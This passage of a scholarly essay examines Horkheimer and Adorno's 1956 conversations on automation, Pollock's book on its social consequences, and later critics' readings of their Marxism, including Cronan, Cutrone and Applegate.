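In 1956 the Institute also published a 318-page book on automation, a subject that takes up one word in the transcript. Its author, Pollock, had helped found the Institute and had been Horkheimer's friend since their youth. Maus (1959), reviewing the series *Frankfurter Beiträge zur Soziologie*, explains that the book expanded an essay Pollock had written for a volume in honor of Horkheimer's sixtieth birthday. Adorno co-edited the series, which included both the book and the birthday volume. The published extracts from the 1956 talks don't name Pollock, but Adorno and Horkheimer probably knew his argument.

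In a Polish review of the English edition of Pollock's *The Economic and Social Consequences of Automation*, Chodorowski (1961) quotes Pollock's definition of automation as a production technique, introduced since the Second World War, in which machines control other machines. It aims to have machines do everything that people did before, as far as is economical. Pollock's evidence is mostly American and runs to the end of 1955. Even in the United States, data were hard to get because employers feared workers' reactions and hid how much labor the new devices saved.

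Pollock's main concern is unemployment, which had not appeared yet because dismissed workers were finding other jobs and the growing electronics industry was hiring. American unions were already asking for help for workers who lost their jobs to automation, gradual retirement for older workers, public works, and shorter hours at the same pay, as in the shoe factory with the halved week.

Pollock also makes a political argument, which Maus quotes. He thinks it a mistake to expect the pace of automation to regulate itself. If each firm follows only its own interest, small and medium-sized businesses won't survive, and a new "aristocracy" of workers close to management will separate from everyone else. Authoritarian rule could then become unavoidable. His remedy is a planned economy, and he expects automatic technology to make planning much easier. Frey quotes a hopeful passage from the book,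 in which Pollock says that automation, deliberately used for human welfare, could "banish poverty relatively quickly from the face of the earth".

Pollock therefore shares Horkheimer's belief that society could meet everyone's needs and Adorno's belief that it would have to plan to do so. Unlike Horkheimer and Adorno, who hardly mention machines in their private talks, he describes them and shows concern for the people they replace. *On the work of Friedrich Pollock*, a blog post on The Charnel-House, points out that he uses Marxist concepts such as "relative surplus population" (workers whom capital has no use for) without ever mentioning Marx. Horkheimer and Adorno talk about Marx all the time in private.

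Pollock's forecast did not hold at first, because new jobs kept absorbing displaced workers for longer than he had expected. Maus thought in 1959 that the facts were confirming the forecast, but West Germany was approaching full employment. Frey recounts that in a 1967 lecture in Vienna, Adorno still called technological unemployment a specter and thought that fear of it was helping the far right.

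### How much did they know about industrial work?

Thies begins by saying that early critical theory made no substantial contribution to the theory of industrial work. He suspects that Horkheimer, Adorno and their colleague Herbert Marcuse trusted Marx so much on this subject that they saw no need for research of their own. They also believed that nobody could understand one part of society apart from the whole, so they saw little value in studying a single factory. Since they thought capitalism was beyond reform, they took little interest in improving working conditions.

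Thies also objects to the concept of work that Adorno and Horkheimer took from Marx. Marx modeled it on the craftsman who shapes an object, and this model doesn't suit services, where people deal mainly with other people. The 1956 talks support his objection. Horkheimer measures workers against the craftsman when he complains that they no longer engage with objects, but the one job in a better society that Adorno describes, the lift attendant's, is a service and produces no object. Neither man describes an automated process or asks what a worker does all day beside an automatic machine.

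Pollock's *Automation* partly answers this objection. Thies leaves the book out and discusses Pollock only as a theorist of "state capitalism". It explains how automatic production works, compares rival definitions and lists 282 publications. However, Pollock relied on other people's reports and mainly asked how many workers industry would need and what would happen to the others, so readers learn less from him about what the work was like.

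The Institute had looked into that more directly in *Betriebsklima* ("workplace climate"), a short study of the Mannesmann steel company in the Ruhr, published in the same series. Thies calls the Institute's postwar projects of this kind half-hearted. He also notes Adorno's view that one can't study workplace climate or satisfaction with wages without looking at society as a whole. Thies's criticism holds for Horkheimer and Adorno but is too sweeping for the Institute. According to Maus, *Betriebsklima* refers to an "unknown working class" and warns that both the old formulas and the new clichés about workers get in the way of understanding their situation. Horkheimer's remark on 15 March that people are nothing more than workers is one such formula.

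## If society can produce enough, why does domination continue?

Adorno and Horkheimer agreed that the world's farms and factories could already supply everyone, so scarcity couldn't explain why most people still spent their lives working under someone else's orders. Adorno offered his most direct alternative explanation on the afternoon of 25 March, while defending utopian thinking.

Horkheimer and Adorno start that session by criticizing themselves. Horkheimer worries that "change" and "otherness", their words for a different society, may only give a "metaphysical gilding" to bourgeois desires. Adorno adds an objection he finds in Marx and Hegel, who taught that the ideal always lies in the next step, so anyone who holds up a complete picture of a better world has stopped thinking historically.

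Adorno replies that this criticism is out of date, because society now absorbs everything and a further step within it leads nowhere new. He adds that the forces of production would allow people to eliminate need. When Horkheimer calls this "a reversion to utopianism", Adorno says that the critique of utopianism assumed technology was too primitive, which nobody can maintain today. What remains is "the pure contradiction between the forces and relations of production", as in the bakery that could feed everyone if it were owned differently.

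Adorno describes Marx and Engels's critique of the utopian socialists too narrowly. The *Communist Manifesto* also criticized them for appealing to society as a whole instead of to the workers. Better machines don't remove that objection, which could also be made against Adorno, because on 12 March he had suggested talking "to mankind once again as in the eighteenth century".

Horkheimer first replies that "Marx had already made that claim." Adorno says it was probably not yet true in Marx's time. Neither explains how one could tell when it became true, so Adorno could also be making the claim too early.

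Horkheimer then returns to his worry that whatever they mention to describe a better world, such as having enough to eat or not working from morning to night, "has something ideological about it". He says that Marx opposed only what he thought obsolete, and adds, "We in contrast are Romantics." His worry is a useful warning against grand ideals but a weak objection to wanting food and rest. The ten-hour day was not an illusion just because the workers who campaigned for it had an interest in getting it.

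### Why people put up with it

Adorno suggests on 15 March that many people see through the social order and still tolerate the gap between what exists and what is possible. He says that giving up on utopia means deciding in favor of something "even though I know perfectly well that it is a swindle", and he calls this the root of the trouble. Horkheimer explains that people's strength to do the right thing is "kept on a leash".

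A few remarks later, Adorno nevertheless hopes that their own text will make readers "feel the scales falling from their eyes". On 30 March he says the fault lies "exclusively with ideology", so all would be well if they could dissolve the delusion in other people's minds. Horkheimer answers that the state of consciousness is not the only cause. He argues that if the rich handed something over to the needy, the needy would eventually overwhelm them. On this account, the rich have a reason to refuse that does not depend on delusion.

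Adorno also thinks class has become hard to see. On 12 March, after Horkheimer says that people in the East are degenerating into beasts of burden, Adorno quotes Nietzsche's "No herdsman and one herd" and speaks of "a kind of false classless society", which looks like the perfect classless society but is the very opposite. He presumably means that people increasingly live and think alike without gaining any control over their lives. Horkheimer finds this "too reactionary", perhaps because Nietzsche despised the herd. Horkheimer wants to explain why mankind has to pass through such a stage, and he sees some progress in workers now saying openly that productivity will rise if employers treat them nicely.

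Adorno then drafts an address to mankind: "you are upholding a system that threatens to destroy you". He says an appeal to class won't work any more, "since today you are really all proletarians". For Marx, proletarians were people who owned no means of production and had to sell their labor power. Adorno stretches the word to cover everyone who depends on a system they can't control. A company director may depend on the market as much as a cleaner does, but the director has a much better reason to keep things as they are.

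Adorno and Horkheimer had neither a class to address nor a party to write for. Horkheimer asks on 13 March in whose interest they are writing, and on 25 March whether practice without a party can be anything but reformism or quietism. Adorno sees no point in founding a party, and predicts on 30 March that a new left-wing socialist party would either trail behind the Communists or end up like the German Social Democrats and the British Labour Party.

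### Sudden change or defeat

Adorno still thinks change is possible. On 12 March he says his "innermost feeling" is that everything has shut down for the moment, "but it could all change at a moment's notice". He argues that society is gaining control over its citizens while becoming more irrational. As long as that tension lasts, society can't reach an equilibrium that would end all spontaneity, and he can't imagine such madness without forces rising against it. Horkheimer says he can, because mankind is destroying itself.

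Adorno's argument is the more interesting of the two, but it is incomplete. Tension may show that an order is unstable without showing that people will replace it with something better. His one concrete example was his belief that American voters would not tolerate Richard Nixon as vice president. He described their instinct as an authority that could prevent total catastrophe, which Horkheimer called reformist. But Eisenhower kept Nixon on the ticket, and they won easily that November.

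Horkheimer says on 25 March that "today we have to declare ourselves defeatists", though "not in a fatalistic way", and he still believes there can be moments when everything might be turned upside down. Two weeks earlier he had said more flatly that things cannot change in the long run. He also says on 25 March that even a revolution could not reconcile anyone to the deaths of those already murdered, and he thinks this separates him and Adorno from Marxism.

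Adorno was cautious too. On 15 March he predicted that a new political authority would emerge, then admitted that this was "a shade too mechanistic" and that things might end badly. On 30 March he said they were living, for the first time, in a world where people could no longer imagine a better one. In the same session Horkheimer, the declared defeatist, said that because they were still allowed to live, they had an obligation to do something. They disagreed less about the chances of success than about what followed from poor chances. Adorno thought that keeping the possibility in view was already a form of practice, while Horkheimer kept asking for a direction.

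### What Adorno said in public in 1968

Adorno returned to the problem in 1968 in "Late Capitalism or Industrial Society?", his opening lecture to a congress of German sociologists. The title refers to a debate about whether modern technology had made Marx obsolete. In the published text, *Einleitungsvortrag zum 16. Deutschen Soziologentag* (1969), Adorno answers that society is industrial in its productive forces and capitalist in its relations of production.

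In 1968, Adorno repeats much of what he had said privately in 1956, including the line from Nietzsche. He says that even in the poorest countries nobody need go hungry any longer, and that what Marx and Engels denounced as utopia has become a *handgreifliche Möglichkeit*, a tangible possibility. Dennis Redmond's English translation (Adorno 1968) has "palpable reality" instead, which is a serious mistake because Adorno's next sentence attacks the illusion that utopia has already arrived.

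But Adorno no longer speaks of a pure contradiction between the forces and relations of production. He says a dialectical theory should be the last to treat them as opposite poles, because each contains the other. Marx was too optimistic in expecting the forces to burst the relations, which have survived through piecemeal measures such as state intervention and arms production. Under the threat of war, governments spend an enormous share of society's output on weapons. Adorno argues that without this spending, much of that output would go unsold and economic crises would return.

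This is a better explanation than the one Adorno gave in 1956, when he said that the forces and relations of production were in conflict but not how the relations had survived. It also helps explain why spare productive capacity doesn't shorten the working day. Adorno says people come to regard full employment as the ideal, instead of liberation from work under someone else's command.

Adorno still expects change to depend on what people do. Those with an interest in it far outnumber the industrial proletariat, but having that interest no longer means being able to act on it. He sees signs of resistance among the young, and he ends by saying that the spell, however impenetrable, is only a spell. He had used the same image on 12 March 1956.

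### Exploitation or domination?

Cronan argues that Adorno and Horkheimer replaced Marx's account of exploitation with one of domination, and so returned to a position that Marx had already moved beyond ("Post-Marxism is pre-Marxism redux"). In his rejoinder to critics, he explains the difference with an argument from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Parents dominate small children without having interests opposed to theirs, whereas exploitation creates opposed interests because one side gains what the other loses. Wright also warned that if domination is the basic concept, class becomes one form of oppression among many and has no special role in explaining the others.

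Wright's distinction is sound, but Cronan often handles the evidence carelessly. He says that Adorno gives people "always being humiliated" absolute priority over economic analysis. In the transcript, the phrase comes from a question about nature, in which Adorno wonders whether people hit out at the outside world because others keep humiliating them. Horkheimer replies, "It's possible." Cronan also replaces "you" with "[we]" in "you are really all proletarians", which makes a line from an imagined speech read like a finding about society.

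Cronan's most serious mistake is his reading of the word "catastrophe". According to him, Horkheimer says that classes must be abolished because the forces of production are strong enough, and Adorno sees this new prospect of freedom as a path to catastrophe. But Horkheimer is reporting Marx's view, and Cronan leaves out the words "Marx says". Adorno then says that if they let history go its own way and "just give it a little push", it will end in a catastrophe for mankind. Horkheimer answers that only socialism could prevent this, and Adorno replies, "That's what we say too." Adorno fears what will happen if nobody changes the relations of production, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he fears the end of work.

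Haziran Zeller comes closer to Adorno's meaning in *The politics of Critical Theory*, a 2017 panel discussion with Cutrone and Suchanek. Zeller says that Adorno and Horkheimer distrusted the idea that growing productive forces break through social relations on their own.

Neither man uses the word "exploitation" in the published extracts, which favors Cronan, although Adorno does say that work reliably supports only those who get others to do it for them. Adorno's remark that the fault lies exclusively with ideology would be better evidence for Cronan than the lines he quotes. Adorno's 1942 essay "Reflections on Class Theory" also gives Cronan a stronger case. It explains workers' higher living standards as a benefit that the rulers pay for out of monopoly profits to keep themselves secure. If wages depend on what rulers think prudent, Marx's theory of surplus explains less.

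The 1968 lecture counts against Cronan. Adorno says that domination over people still operates through the economic process, and he complains that sociologists water down the relations of production into concepts such as power and social control. Cronan makes nearly the same complaint. Adorno also explains why he can't rely on exploitation alone. In Marx's theory, only living labor produces surplus value. If technical progress keeps reducing the share of living labor in production, the theory loses its basis, and Adorno admits that classes are extremely hard to explain objectively without it. Cronan is right that exploitation recedes in Adorno's work, but automation is part of the reason, and Adorno treats the loss as a problem.

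Michael Clune, whose reply appeared alongside Cronan's review, accepts the description and defends the shift. He says that for nearly a century hardly anyone has considered the labor theory of value defensible, that the richest Americans have grown richer mainly through pay rather than through owning capital, and that free-market ideology has helped drive inequality. He concludes that critics should ask why people find that ideology attractive. Adorno's remark about the swindle raises a similar question. But Clune wants to drop Marx's economics, whereas in 1956 Adorno insisted on keeping Marx's vocabulary. Clune also blames Adorno for thinking that Marx cared about equality, but Horkheimer said this, not Adorno.

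Jennifer Ashton, another respondent, points out that pay can divide people as sharply as property does. Since about 1979, American productivity has kept rising while ordinary workers' wages have stalled, and top executives' pay rose more than 725 percent between 1978 and 2011. Her figures are also a good reason to doubt that everyone is a proletarian.

Nicholas Brown reacted to the talks with "visceral embarrassment" and concluded that nobody was meant to interpret them. He goes further than Jay, who only warns against giving rough notes the weight of finished work. Brown's conclusion is reasonable for the stray remarks, but Adorno evidently meant the argument about forces and relations of production, since he repeated it to an audience of sociologists twelve years later.

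Brown also doubts that anyone can separate economics from culture as neatly as Cronan does. The rate of exploitation depends on what a society counts as a minimum standard of living, which is partly a matter of custom. His other example is Marx's account of mechanization, in which employers brought in machines after the law limited the working day and they could no longer get more out of each worker by adding hours. A political decision thus led to mechanization. Adorno and Horkheimer never supply this kind of historical detail.

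### Did Marxism abandon them?

Cutrone (2012), in *On Horkheimer and Adorno's Marxism in 1956*, rejects Cronan's starting point. He says that Marx's subject was always the domination of society by capital. Marx wrote the process as M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities, including labor power, and their product sells for more money. A factory owner who stops expanding loses out to competitors, so he too is subject to the process. Cutrone adds that Marx wanted wage laborers to abolish wage labor, and he quotes Horkheimer's claim in the 1940 essay "The Authoritarian State" that the Industrial Revolution made "not work but the workers superfluous". This is close to what Horkheimer later called the false abolition of work.

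This is a good answer to Cronan, though Cutrone overstates it when he calls the emphasis on exploitation mistaken. The extra money at the end of M–C–M′ comes from the surplus that workers produce, so Marx needed both concepts. Cutrone also cites the 1968 lecture for the claim that wages are a cut of profits, granted to prevent revolution, but Adorno doesn't say this there. Cutrone may be thinking of the 1942 essay.

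Cutrone says that Adorno and Horkheimer didn't abandon Marxism but that Marxism "had abandoned them". He has to account for Horkheimer's statement on 30 March that their theory no longer has anything in common with Marx and that "our thoughts are no longer a function of the proletariat". The context supports Cutrone's reading a little, because Horkheimer names this as a source of uncertainty now that there is no party, so he is describing a loss rather than announcing a break. But if wage laborers are to abolish wage labor, somebody has to expect them to do it, and neither man does. Martin Suchanek makes this objection in the panel discussion with Cutrone and colleagues, saying that the Frankfurt School can't identify a revolutionary subject.

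Cutrone also makes the two men sound more united than they were. He quotes Adorno's wish for a theory faithful to Marx, Engels and Lenin, and Horkheimer's reply, "Who would not subscribe to that?" Adorno had added that the theory should keep up with the most advanced culture, and Horkheimer went on to say that this attitude had "something of Don Quixote about it". Cutrone's claim that the two men saw potential in the French and Italian Communist parties rests on little more than Horkheimer's guess that a manifesto might, at best, have some success in France and Italy.

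Cutrone places the talks in the aftermath of Khrushchev's speech against Stalin, which he thinks signaled a possible opening for the international left. Khrushchev gave the speech behind closed doors on 25 February. Langbart (2020), in *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 1956*, says that rumors first reached the American ambassador in Moscow on 10 March, and that Washington got a detailed summary or a copy only in mid-May. The West German periodical APuZ (1956) lists a *New York Times* article of 16 March and a Reuters report of 18 March as the most reliable accounts then available. John Rettie, the Reuters correspondent who broke the story, recalls in the *New Statesman* that the *New York Times* published a leaked text in early June.

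The sessions of 12, 13 and 15 March came before these press reports, and those from 24 March onward came after. Adorno and Horkheimer could have read about the speech before they discussed a Leninist manifesto on 25 March, but they never mention it in the published extracts. Khrushchev's name comes up once, on 13 March, when Adorno says that people become Khrushchevs only because they "keep getting hit over the head". Cutrone's link is possible for the later sessions, but no direct evidence supports it. The Hungarian uprising, which he counts as part of the same crisis, began in October.

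Applegate (2013), in *Improvising the Future*, is less concerned with whether the two men were Marxists. He treats the talks as a model for a new kind of manifesto that encourages action without directing it. He relies on Horkheimer's statement that they reject "not practice but telling others what to do", which is good evidence for this reading. The version of the essay on the blog of its publisher, Telos Press, also contains a damaging misquotation. Adorno says that theory exists to tell people what they can do "about establishing communism", but Applegate has "without establishing communism".

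Adorno and Horkheimer's conversation was more improvised than the text they wanted to write. On 30 March, Horkheimer says they have to point out the direction in which people must travel. He agrees that theory should not be a recipe, but when he begins to say what happens to a theory that has no connection with a recipe at all, Adorno finishes his sentence by saying that it "negates itself."
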